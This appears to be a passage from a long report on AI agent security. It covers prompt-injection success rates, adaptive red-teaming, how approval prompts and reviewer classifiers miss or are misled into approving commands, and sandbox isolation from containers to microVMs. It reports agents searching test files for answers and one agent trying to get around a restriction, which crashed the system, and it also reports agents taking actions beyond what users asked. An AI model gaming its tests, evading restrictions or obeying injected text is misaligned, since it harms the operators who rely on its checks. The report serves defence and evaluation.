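OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family shows most clearly why ranking models by their average injection rates can mislead. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives average success rates for indirect injection in OpenAI's own tests of 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna, so Luna did best. But Luna was also the only model to follow any of the real GitHub attacks that Nakibly and Babo replayed. Anyone who used OpenAI's averages to choose a model for sorting issues would have picked the one most susceptible to those attacks.

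A fair comparison would change one thing at a time. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) proposes such a method, based on a study of 14 models. Until more testers work that way, operators will learn most from a test that resembles their own agent and task.

### Fixed and adaptive tests

A fixed test uses the same list of attacks on every model. It takes few resources to run and is easy to repeat, so it is useful for checking whether an update has made an agent worse. But *AutoPI* (2026) points out that it measures robustness only to those attacks, and real attackers aren't limited to them. In an adaptive test, the attacker sees what failed and revises the next attempt.

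*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) changed how researchers judge defences. For most of the 12 published defences it examined, the original tests had found attack success rates near zero, but those tests used attacks that weren't designed to beat the particular defence. Attackers who adapted to each defence got past most of them more than 90% of the time.

NIST, the US standards agency, also concluded from its experiments that tests of agent hijacking need to be adaptive, because a system that withstands known attacks can still have other weaknesses.

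Nguyen and colleagues tested explicit warnings in the prompt against a set of 20 attacks, using the tasks where agents were most vulnerable. The warnings cut the attacks' average success rate from 58.2% to 14.3%, which is a big improvement for a few lines of text. But the attacks stayed the same after the warnings were added, and an attacker who knew about the warnings would probably succeed more often.

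People can adapt their attacks, as software can. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, designed a public competition with the British and American government AI institutes and several laboratories. Participants made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack agents without the user noticing. Gray Swan's *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised* reports successful attacks on every model. Nguyen and colleagues report over 8,000 successes across 13 models, so roughly 3% of attempts worked.

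### What developers report for newer models

AI developers now use adaptive attackers in their own tests. Anthropic, for example, has used Shade, an automated attacker built by Gray Swan. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one version of the test. Gray Swan recorded 85 realistic jobs done by coding and personal agents, and picked a point in each where an outsider could plausibly have placed text. Shade writes an injection for that point, the model continues the job from there, and the attack counts as a success if the model meets the attacker's goal. Gray Swan had trained Shade against Claude models, so it may be less effective against other models and make them look safer than they are.

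SuperAlign collects Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, whose vulnerability varied greatly with the setting and the number of attempts. In a constrained setting with coding tools, Shade never succeeded in 200 attempts, with or without extra safeguards. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. Within 200 attempts, Shade succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

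Later models did better. Anthropic reports in its system card (a developer's account of its tests of a model) that Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, achieved the best result yet on an injection benchmark by Gray Swan. Digital Applied (2026) cites coding tests from the same card in which the attacker had 200 attempts at each scenario. Adaptive attacks succeeded at a rate of 0.41% against Mythos 5, compared with 2.09% against Claude Opus 4.8. According to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, robustness to indirect injection improved again with the versions released in September.

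OpenAI's figures have moved in the same direction. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that 2.87% of attacks succeeded in October. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol in August was 3.77%, so this is a modest gain if the two tests are comparable. Direct injection, where the user is the attacker, is close to solved by comparison, with a success rate of 0.01% against GPT-6 Sol.

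PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* describes itself as the only known benchmark to have successfully attacked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor sells protection for AI systems and so has an interest in finding weaknesses, but the claim also reflects well on the model, since other testers' attacks apparently failed.

Newer models are substantially harder to fool, and the evidence for this is much more convincing because it comes from adaptive tests rather than a fixed list of attacks. Even when the average success rate is low, a particular attack can still usually work, as Rehberger's did against Claude Opus 5. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports research in which more training on attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection of successful attacks may consist mostly of one attack repeated.

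### How much hostile text is there?

Injections are rare on the public web. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion pages from a public web archive and confirmed injections on 9,676, or about one page in 124,000. Site operators had placed 81% of these injections, while only 1.8% came from ordinary users, for example in forum comments.

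Many of the people who wrote these injections had aims other than theft, such as stopping AI systems from using their content, identifying visiting bots, or improving their own reputation in AI-written answers. Khodayari and colleagues also tested injections on 13 models by asking them to summarise the pages. The models followed the injections up to 8% of the time when they received a page as plain text, and 0.2–1.1% of the time when the page's structure was intact.

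The count is probably too low, because Khodayari and colleagues searched for known phrases and would have missed unfamiliar wording. It also comes from an October 2025 archive. Nakibly and Babo cite a study of web archives by Google's threat intelligence team, which found a similar mix of motives and a rise in malicious attempts between late 2025 and early 2026.

Some attackers manipulate search rankings so that agents are more likely to land on their pages. Hyrax (2026) summarises two live campaigns that did this, both found by the security company Zscaler. Both also hid their instructions from human readers. When Zscaler tested the campaigns on different models, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed the first and the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite passed it. These were tests, so they don't show that any agent followed the pages' instructions in real use.

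At the average rate Nakibly and Babo measured on GitHub, an agent that read 1,000 random items a day would encounter a hidden attack about once every nine years. But an agent that sorts issues reads whatever people send to its own project, and Google's Gemini CLI repository received four of the 43 attacks in less than six months.

In November 2026, 34 of the 43 attacks were still online and intact, some in issues that maintainers had closed. Only one of the attacked projects had removed the item containing the attack. An agent that searches old issues for duplicates could read the same attack many times.

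Nakibly and Babo work for Radware, which, like Zscaler, sells security products, so both companies benefit when customers worry about injections. Radware's findings are easier to believe because they are fairly reassuring despite that interest. The web study and the GitHub study counted posted text and did not look for victims. Some of that text may have come from researchers, since six of the GitHub attacks sent data to services that researchers favour for testing.

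Evidence about harm is even scarcer. Luna obeyed eight of the GitHub attacks in the replay, but four of those only made it apply labels the attacker wanted. A wrong label is a nuisance in most projects, but it could be serious in one where labels decide whether an issue passes a security check. Claude Opus 5.5, a model that resists such attacks, returned no answer in 22 of the 43 replays, so an outsider who could not command an agent might still stop it from doing its job.

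### From one encounter to many

Suppose an agent obeys a hostile text with probability p. It then resists that text with probability 1 − p. If each encounter is independent of the others, the agent resists n hostile texts in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and so the chance that it obeys at least one is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 0.1%, 100 encounters give a 9.5% chance of at least one success, and 1,000 give 63.2%. The chance passes one half after 693 encounters. Other values of p give:

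| Chance of obeying one hostile text | 10 encounters | 100 encounters | 1,000 encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | over 99.9% |
| 3% | 26.3% | 95.2% | over 99.9% |

The bottom row is close to OpenAI's recent averages. The variable n is the number of encounters with hostile text, which are much rarer than readings. At the web's average injection rate, an agent would have to open about 12 million pages to encounter 100 injections.

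Before using a published percentage as p, an operator has to know whether it is the share of attempts that succeed or the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. If 0.41% of individual attempts succeed, and attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 200 attempts at the same scenario has a 56% chance of succeeding at least once. If 0.41% is instead the share of scenarios broken after 200 attempts at each, the agent is much more robust.

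A test with no failures doesn't establish that p is zero either. In *NetInjectBench*, Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues (2026) tested agents that manage computer networks. With a gate that checked official approval records before any high-impact action, none of 240 attacks succeeded, compared with 82.5% without defences. By their calculation, the true rate could still be as high as 1.58%, which would mean an 80% chance of at least one success in 100 encounters. The gate's true rate is probably lower, because it follows fixed rules. A defence that relies on the model's judgement would have to stop about 3,800 attacks without a failure to show, by the same calculation, that p is below 0.1%, and those attacks would have to resemble the ones the agent will face in use.

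### Correlated failures and persistent attackers

Real encounters are not independent. If every attempt on the Opus 4.6 computer-use agent had an independent 17.8% chance of success, Shade would have succeeded 86% of the time within ten attempts and almost always within 200. It actually succeeded 78.6% of the time within 200. Evidently, nearly all of Shade's attempts failed in some scenarios, while in others it succeeded quickly.

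When failures cluster like this, the formula overstates a single operator's chance of at least one success. Suppose one deployment in ten has a weakness that gives hostile text a 1% chance of working at each encounter, and the other nine are immune. The average is 0.1%, so the formula gives 63.2% after 1,000 encounters. Only about 10% of the deployments will have obeyed hostile text by then, including nearly all of those with the weakness. That is still a serious risk for an operator who doesn't know which group a deployment belongs to.

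Clustering is worse for users as a group. Thousands of people run the same model in the same harness, so an injection that works on one installation will probably work on many others. Independent failures would harm a few users each week, whereas a shared weakness may cause no harm for months and then harm many users at once.

A persistent attacker also undermines the formula, because p rises as the attacker learns from each failure. Anyone can install a popular coding agent, copy a public workflow and privately test injections until one works, so the target may see only the finished version. Khan rehearsed the Cline injection this way, and it never failed. For an operator in Cline's position, p was close to 100% on the first encounter, whatever the model's benchmark average.

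The formula is therefore most useful for background exposure, such as injections an agent happens to encounter while browsing. It is of little use for assessing an attacker who has chosen a particular operator and has time to prepare.

### When a low rate is good enough

Many operators will reasonably decide that the risk is small enough to accept. For example, an agent might open 100 web pages a day to write a news digest, on a machine with no private files or logged-in accounts. At the average rate that Khodayari and colleagues found, it would encounter an injection about once every 3.4 years. If it obeyed 3% of them, it would have about a 0.9% chance of obeying one in a given year. The most likely result would be a spoiled digest, which wouldn't justify spending a weekend on elaborate defences.

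The argument holds for an imperfect model as long as the likely loss is smaller than the cost of preventing it. People accept similar risks whenever they install software written by strangers. Better models strengthen the argument, because a model that obeys injected instructions half as often halves this kind of background risk.

A 0.9% annual risk would be hard to accept for an agent that can publish software to a million computers. The average for random web pages would also be the wrong estimate for that agent, because attackers have more reason to prepare an attack on it. At the same 0.9% risk, a company running 1,000 agents that write news digests should expect about nine of them to obey an injected instruction at least once each year, which is still tolerable if each agent can spoil only its own digest.

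## Do approval prompts and automatic reviewers restore the assumption?

A coding agent's harness can put a decision between what the model proposes and what runs. If that decision always matched what the operator wanted, it would hardly matter who had influenced the model. There are four common ways to make it:

| Who or what decides | What the decider sees | What must be true for the decision to represent the operator's will |
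|---|---|---|
| A person, each time | The command, usually without its effects | The person reads it, understands what it will do, and wants that done |
| A list of pre-approved commands | The text of the command | The operator foresaw everything the listed commands can do |
| A one-time decision to trust a folder | The folder's name, plus whatever the operator knows about its origin | Everything in the folder, now and later, comes from people the operator trusts |
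| A second model that reviews actions | The proposed action and part of the conversation | The operator has made clear what is allowed, and the model applies it correctly |

Most coding agents combine several of these, while OpenClaw by default runs host commands with none of them.

### Lists and trusted folders

A list of pre-approved commands spares the operator from approving the same test run repeatedly. The harness checks whether each command is on the list, but not why the model issued it. In *Prompt injection to RCE in AI agents* (October 2025), the security company Trail of Bits found that approving a command by name does not determine what it will do.

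People also pre-approve very broad sets of commands. When Anthropic announced auto mode as the default in August 2026, it reported that 49.5% of active users of its command-line tool had pre-approved some shell commands. It also reported that 5% allowed any command and another 43% had rules allowing interpreters such as Python, which are nearly as broad because an interpreter can run almost any program. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of its own staff did the same.

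A user's decision to trust a folder also covers files added to it later. *README / docs refactor* (2025), a revision of the documentation for OpenAI's Codex, explains that once a user trusts a folder, Codex can change files there without asking and needs approval only to leave the folder or run something outside its sandbox. The next time the user downloads other people's contributions, the folder will contain text that didn't exist when the user decided to trust it.

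According to Claude Code's documentation, a project's own settings files cannot start a session in auto mode or in the mode that skips permission checks. The user has to choose those modes outside those files.

### How carefully do people approve?

Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), and 97% according to the August announcement. A careful user would also approve 97 commands in 100 if 97 were harmless, so these figures don't prove carelessness. Users do reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work, but they may just be asking for a different approach.

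A controlled study gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and had them work with Claude Code in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with approval fatigue.

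Anthropic published this study to justify replacing human approval with auto mode, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also had no code of their own to lose, so people working on their own machines may well be more careful. But they would have to refuse dangerous commands nearly four times as often as the testers did to catch half of them.

Practitioners describe themselves more favourably. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee who checked every request called it exhausting.

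In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

- People who approved every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach.
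- People who decided only the actions that a model passed on to them blocked 53.9%.
- People who set their own standing rules in advance blocked about 40%.

The standing rules did worst because people seldom used them to decide anything in advance. They set 114 of 140 rules to "ask me", then approved two-thirds of the overreach when the agent asked. All three groups reported a high sense of control, so that feeling is a poor indicator of whether the prompts work.

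Yan's participants caught far more than Anthropic's testers did. This may be because they saw few prompts and each one described the action in plain language, although the studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

Asking for approval more often could reduce safety. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires, and finds that sending every decision to that person can be less safe than sending fewer. The result doesn't come from observing people, but it fits the decline in Anthropic's study. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) proposes that agents should confirm the goal and its limits before they start, instead of only asking about individual actions.

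### What an accurate prompt leaves out

Even a rested and attentive person may not know what a command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports and counted 31 in which an uninformative approval prompt contributed to the reported problem. A command that runs a project's setup script looks routine, but approving it allows everything in the script to run.

*Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two cases, neither an attack, in which auto mode allowed exactly the command the user had requested. In one, a deployment tool also overwrote a source file, and in the other, a database update also deleted three tables. The paper's remedy is to run the command in a sandbox first and give the reviewer a short report of what changed, which adds about half a second to each command the reviewer allows.

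A report of the effects still wouldn't show who had led the agent to propose the command. Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a crash, and the agent asks permission to install a package. The model may have inferred from the code that the package was missing, or a stranger may have named it in a false error report, as in Tenet's attack through Sentry. The approval prompt shows the same command in both cases, so the developer can read it correctly, judge it a sensible step towards fixing the crash, and still approve a package that a stranger chose.

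People mostly judge requests by whether they fit the task. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 67.3% were less likely to grant a request that didn't fit. This is a good way to catch a clumsy injection, but an attacker who can guess the task can write an injection that fits it. A harness could help a suspicious reviewer by listing the outside sources the model had read before making a proposal, but it couldn't reliably identify which sources had influenced the model.

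### Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026, and in recent versions of Claude Code it is the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan. An action goes through these steps:

1. Claude Code applies the user's own rules. It suspends very broad permissions, such as one for any Python program, because they would let commands skip the review.
2. It lets through most actions that only read, and most edits inside the project folder.
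3. It sends nearly everything else to a classifier, a second model that decides whether to block the action. The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, and reasons at more length only about actions that the quick check flags.
4. If the classifier blocks the action, Claude looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

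Separately, another check scans tool outputs for likely injections and adds a warning before Claude reads them.

The classifier receives the user's messages, Claude's tool calls and the project's standing instructions. It does not receive tool outputs, so text on a web page cannot reach it directly. It also does not receive Claude's explanations, so Claude cannot use them to persuade it to approve an action. Anthropic accepts that the classifier will sometimes lack information it needs. For example, if Claude cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether Claude found the job's number in a search or made it up.

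The classifier therefore judges whether an action is dangerous and whether the user authorised it, without trying to work out who prompted it. If an operator types "don't push", the classifier will enforce that limit, but the limit can disappear if Claude Code later condenses the conversation to save space. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anything that needs a firm guarantee.

### Codex's auto-review

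OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex in April 2026. Codex works inside a sandbox and has to ask for approval before doing anything beyond it, such as contacting a blocked website. With Auto-review on, a second Codex agent answers most of these requests in place of the user. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox's limits stay the same.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer route in four of those seven cases, so it stopped for a person only three times.

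This reviewer does see tool outputs, which help it identify what a command will affect but also expose it to text written by outsiders. Trębacz and colleagues report that their testers sometimes misled the reviewer into approving commands, and they do not present it as a guarantee of security. The reviewer also never checks what Codex does inside the sandbox.

### How often the reviewers are wrong

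The vendors' own tests produced fairly low error rates. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, found much higher ones for Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, a coding agent from Alibaba. They gave the agents operations tasks such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files:

| Tester and product | Actions tested | Missed | Wrongly blocked |
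|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Code | 52 real actions that exceeded the user's request | 17% | – |
| Anthropic, Claude Code | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% | – |
| Anthropic, Claude Code | 10,000 real tool calls by employees | – | 0.4% |
| OpenAI, Codex | Synthetic actions that exceeded the user's request | 9.7% | – |
| OpenAI, Codex | Synthetic injections aimed at running code, stealing secrets or uploading data | 0.7% | – |
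| OpenAI, Codex | Real requests to leave the sandbox | – | At most 0.9% |
| Yang and colleagues, Claude Code | 24 out-of-scope and 52 authorised actions | 54% | 37% |
| Yang and colleagues, Codex | 84 out-of-scope and 116 authorised actions | 93% | 10% |
| Yang and colleagues, Qwen Code | 35 out-of-scope and 49 authorised actions | 80% | 31% |

Anthropic's 17% miss rate is about nine actions out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. It also reflects a choice to accept more misses in exchange for fewer wrong blocks. The quick check alone missed 6.6% of the dangerous actions but wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. Adding the slower check cut wrong blocks to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, it could take a request to clean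 up a proposed change as permission to overwrite the branch's history.

Yang and colleagues used deliberately ambiguous tasks, which explains much of the difference. In one, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose. The agent proposed deleting another person's files, and the reviewer approved. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared in neither the user's request nor the tool outputs, so the reviewer could not have known it.

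Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating which objects the agent could change. On the same recorded actions, misses fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and wrong blocks fell to 2–3%. When the agents repeated the tasks with the added sentence, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. Real operators would probably write less complete rules than the researchers, who took theirs from the answer key. Even so, stating exactly what an agent may change takes little effort and seems to help a great deal.

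None of those out-of-scope actions came from an attacker. To test injections, Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 scenarios ten times each in July 2026. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. But only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models even without auto mode, so the test is a weak measure of how much the classifier adds. Auto-review made a clearer difference, with 19.03% of attacks succeeding when Codex had full access, compared with 5.83% under Auto-review.

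A determined attacker can evidently do much better than Trajectory Labs' commissioned test suggests. Trajectory Labs developed its attacks against an older Claude model and did not adapt them to the models it tested. Rehberger's attack on Claude Opus 5 usually worked in auto mode, and both auto mode and Auto-review let the AI Now Institute's Friendly Fire program run.

### The case for using them anyway

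Most commands an operator would regret come from ordinary mistakes, and reviewers stop many of these. At Anthropic, auto mode blocked Claude from publishing an internal report on a public code-sharing site after an upload to an internal drive had failed. It also stopped a mass shutdown that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of GPUs.

Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, but these figures are not evidence that auto mode is more dangerous.

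Reviewers make attacks harder too. An injection must manipulate the agent into an action that the reviewer will accept, and in auto mode the attacker can't address the classifier directly.

Convenience affects security because people turn off controls they find too inconvenient. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed. For those users, auto mode's reviewer is a large improvement, even though it misses 17% of dangerous actions. Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode may be less safe for someone who reads every command, and it still recommends human review for high-stakes infrastructure.

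### Approving a command is not writing it

Approval prompts and automatic reviewers reduce the number of harmful commands, but they don't ensure that the remaining commands come from the operator. An operator who approves a command takes responsibility for it, even though someone else may have originated it. With an automatic reviewer, the operator doesn't even see most of the commands that run.

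The reviewers weigh harm as well as permission. In one run by Yang and colleagues, Codex's reviewer rated 30 actions as poorly authorised and of medium risk, but approved 16 of them, usually because it judged the effects to be limited or reversible. This may be a sensible way to avoid disasters, but it lets through actions that the reviewer itself rated as poorly authorised.

An operator comes closest to being the author of an agent's command by permitting one exact command whose effects are fixed. Few useful commands have fixed effects. Even running a project's tests executes whatever code its contributors have written.

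The reduction is still valuable. Suppose an agent obeys 1% of the hostile texts it encounters, and a reviewer stops nine in ten of the resulting commands. If encounters are independent, the chance that at least one harmful command runs in 100 encounters falls from 63.4% to 9.5%. But an operator who chose light isolation because they assumed nobody else could command the agent would still be wrong. The damage from a command the reviewer missed would depend on what that command could reach.

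## What does each type of isolation stop?

Isolation limits what a command can reach once it runs, no matter who chose the command. A fairly weak barrier is enough for accidents, because a mistaken deletion command fails when the system refuses it. That barrier may not stop a program that an outsider wrote to get past it.

Agents sometimes test barriers without an outsider's help. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform on which the Chinese company DeepSeek trains and tests its agents. Some agents searched the platform's own files for the answers to their tests. After the engineers restricted access to those files, one agent tried to get around the restriction and corrupted the file system, which then shut down.

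### Following one file request

Suppose a coding agent on a developer's laptop has started a program from a stranger's repository. The program tries to read config.json, a project file it needs. The program's author wants the developer's private key, which is in another folder on the same disk.

To read from a disk, a program must send a request, known as a system call, to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel checks the request, fetches the data and returns it. The laptop here is the host, the machine on which any isolated environment runs, and its kernel is the host kernel.

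### No isolation

Without isolation, the request takes the shortest route:

program → host kernel → disk

The kernel checks only whether the developer's account may read the file. That account may read both config.json and the private key, so the program can read the key without any component failing. OpenClaw runs commands without a sandbox by default, and the AI Now Institute's Friendly Fire program also ran without one.

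A program that exploited a kernel flaw could take over other accounts or the whole machine. On a laptop with one user, this may do little extra harm, because that user's account can already reach nearly everything of value.

### Operating-system restrictions

An operating system can apply tighter rules to one program than to the account that runs it. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* describes one such tool, sandbox-runtime, which uses bubblewrap on Linux and Apple's Seatbelt on macOS to limit which folders a program can read or change. It also sends the program's network traffic through a proxy that allows only chosen domains.

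program → host kernel, which applies the extra rules → disk

The kernel lets the program read config.json but not the key. This works only if the rules cover the key's folder and the host kernel enforces them correctly. If the operator forgets to cover that folder, the program can read the key without exploiting a vulnerability.

The weakness is that the program still makes system calls directly to the kernel that protects the host. gVisor, an open-source project that takes a different approach, describes such a program as "only one system call away from host compromise". Filters can block system calls the program doesn't need, but some programs need calls so broad that a safe filter is hard or impossible to write.

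Dirty Cow, a Linux flaw that developers fixed in 2016, let an ordinary program take control of memory that belonged to the system. A program with that control may be able to override the rules meant to keep it away from the key.

These restrictions interfere very little with normal work. Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Sandlock*, tested a sandbox they built from Linux's own security features. It added about 5 milliseconds to a command's startup time and did not measurably slow a database. Common tools such as Python, Node and pytest ran unmodified once they had access to their temporary folders.

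Start-up time matters if each command gets a new sandbox, because an agent may run dozens of commands a minute. At 30 commands a minute, Wang and Zheng's sandbox would add a delay of about 0.15 seconds per minute. Docker, the best-known container tool, took roughly a quarter of a second longer than running the command directly, which would add about eight seconds per minute. An operator can avoid most of that delay by keeping one environment open for the whole session.

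Wang and Zheng ran ten checks of their sandbox's rules, and the rules worked as intended in all ten. But they exclude kernel flaws from the threats the sandbox addresses, and they recommend a microVM where hostile users share a machine.

### Containers

A container packages a program with the files and libraries it needs. It gives the program its own view of the file system, the network and the list of running processes.

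program → host kernel, which shows only the container's files → disk

The private key is not visible inside the container unless the operator puts it there, for example by mounting the developer's home folder (making it available inside the container). This is safer than a list of forbidden folders because any folder the operator forgets about stays inaccessible.

A program in a container still shares the host's kernel. Google Cloud says traditional Linux containers "are not sandboxes" because their programs make system calls directly to that kernel. According to Anthropic, Docker's default filter blocks about 44 system calls. Linux has more than 300, so a hostile program can still probe a large part of the kernel.

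A container also depends on its runtime, the software that sets it up. Huici's *The Mighty (micro)Virtual Machine* lists publicly demonstrated container escapes from 2016 to 2025. Several used flaws in runc, Docker's default runtime, including one from 2024 and three from November 2025. The runc maintainers have released fixes for all four, but Huici reports that attackers were exploiting one of the 2025 flaws by mid-2026, so some operators had evidently not updated in time. Huici co-founded a company that sells virtual machines and has a reason to emphasise these failures, but the list does show that escapes recur.

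Even an ordinary command can trigger a kernel bug. One of DeepSeek's agents crashed the kernel by searching the whole file system for some text. DeepSeek runs its containers inside virtual machines, partly as a second security boundary, so such a crash shouldn't take down the physical server. It would still interrupt any other containers in the same virtual machine.

Anthropic rates the strength of containers as "setup dependent". Its example of a hardened container removes administrative powers, makes the main file system read-only, turns off direct network access, limits memory and runs the program under an unprivileged account. These settings leave an attacker fewer ways to reach a flaw in the kernel, which the container still shares with the host.

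### A user-space kernel: gVisor

gVisor puts a second kernel between the program and the host. This second kernel, the Sentry, runs in user space, which means that the host treats it as an ordinary program with few privileges. The request for config.json now has more stages:

1. The program makes a system call to open the file. gVisor intercepts the call before it reaches the host kernel.
2. The Sentry handles the call with its own code. In gVisor's original design it cannot open files on the host, so it asks a helper process called the Gofer.
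3. The Gofer checks that config.json is among the container's files, opens it and passes it back.
4. The Sentry reads the file by making its own, limited call to the host kernel, which fetches the data from the disk.

If the key is not among the container's files, the Gofer won't provide it. To escape through a software flaw, an attacker would generally have to exploit the Sentry first and then the host kernel. A flaw in Linux is unlikely to exist in the Sentry too, because the two share no code. The Sentry is also written in Go, which prevents many of the memory errors behind kernel flaws.

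An attacker who breaks the Sentry controls a process with very limited access to the host. *The True Cost of Containing* (Young, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) found that the Sentry offered programs 211 system calls but needed only 55 of the host's to provide them. Those 55 excluded the calls for opening files and creating network connections, which attackers had often exploited.

gVisor does not protect against some threats. An attacker might exploit the software that starts containers and use it to start one without gVisor. A program inside the sandbox can also still use everything the operator has made available there.

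gVisor's cost depends heavily on what the program does. Anthropic gives these figures:

| Type of work | Slowdown under gVisor |
|---|---|
| Calculation | About none |
| Simple system calls | About 2 times slower |
| Work that opens and closes many files | Up to 10–200 times slower |

Calculation runs at full speed because the program uses the processor directly. gVisor's *Performance Guide* explains that the overhead comes from system calls, so a program that does more work between calls slows down less.

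The worst figure is close to one from 2019, when Young and colleagues found that opening and closing a file on the host took 216 times as long as in an ordinary container. Doing the same with a file in the Sentry's own memory took 12 times as long. Loading popular Python modules from the host, a more realistic job, was usually 2–4 times slower.

gVisor's developers have since improved file access. gVisor (2023) describes a change that lets the Sentry bypass the Gofer, relying on Linux's own file isolation instead. It cut the running time of real workloads by 12%.

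*Caging the Agents* (2026), a more recent report from a healthcare deployment, found that gVisor added 2–5 milliseconds to each new network connection, while the model took 500–3,000 milliseconds to respond. It also reported roughly 20–40% overhead for sequential file reads, which didn't noticeably delay the agents because they spent most of their time waiting for the model. A coding agent that builds a large project opens thousands of small files, so its operator should expect a bigger slowdown and measure it on the actual project.

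### Virtual machines and microVMs

A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel, the guest kernel. The processor's hardware keeps the virtual machine separate from the host. A program called a virtual machine monitor creates it and simulates devices such as its disk.

Firecracker is a monitor that Amazon Web Services (AWS) built to run many small virtual machines, or microVMs, on one server. AWS needed to run different customers' code on the same hardware, and it would accept neither the overhead of traditional virtual machines nor the weaker security of containers (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, *Firecracker*, 2020).

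In a Firecracker microVM, the program's request goes through two full kernels:

1. The program asks the guest kernel for config.json.
2. The guest kernel works out where the file is on the virtual disk and sends a request to that disk.
3. Firecracker receives the request and reads the matching part of a large file on the host, which holds the contents of the virtual disk.
4. The host kernel fetches that part from the physical disk.

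In a virtual machine, the host kernel never receives the program's system calls. If the private key isn't on the virtual disk, the program can't reach it through the guest kernel, even if the attacker fully controls that kernel.

To escape, the attacker would need a flaw in something outside the guest. The flaw could be in Firecracker itself, although a wrapper called the jailer confines Firecracker in a restrictive sandbox. It could also be in KVM, the part of the host's Linux kernel that runs virtual machines, and a flaw there could expose the host directly.

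Firecracker's developers tried to keep the first of these targets small. Amazon Science's *How AWS’s Firecracker virtual machines work* (2020) puts Firecracker at 50,000 lines of code, compared with more than 1.4 million for QEMU, a general-purpose monitor. Firecracker leaves out devices that server programs don't need, such as displays and USB ports.

According to *Seven Years of Firecracker* (Brooker, 2025), AWS's AgentCore service gives each agent session its own Firecracker microVM for up to eight hours, then destroys the microVM. A program that a stranger plants in one session therefore can't carry over into the next user's session, though anything the agent saved to an outside service would remain.

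### What a microVM costs

Anthropic states that Firecracker can start a virtual machine in under 125 milliseconds with less than 5 MiB of memory overhead. *Firecracker* (2021) quotes the specification, which measures startup time from the start request to the launch of the guest's first program. A full Ubuntu system takes longer to become usable. The memory figure covers the monitor's overhead, not the memory that the guest kernel and its programs use.

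A summary of Agache and colleagues' work, also titled *Firecracker* (2020), gives a memory overhead of about 3 MB per microVM, compared with 131 MB for QEMU. It also reports that a microVM completed only about 13,000 small disk reads a second on hardware capable of more than 340,000. Agache and colleagues expected to improve this, so the gap may now be smaller.

Getting the right software into an agent's environment often takes longer than starting the virtual machine. *Readie* (2026) studied 6,833 agent sessions and found that downloading software at the start caused long delays. Restoring a snapshot, a saved copy of a running environment, made a sandbox ready in 0.29–0.42 seconds.

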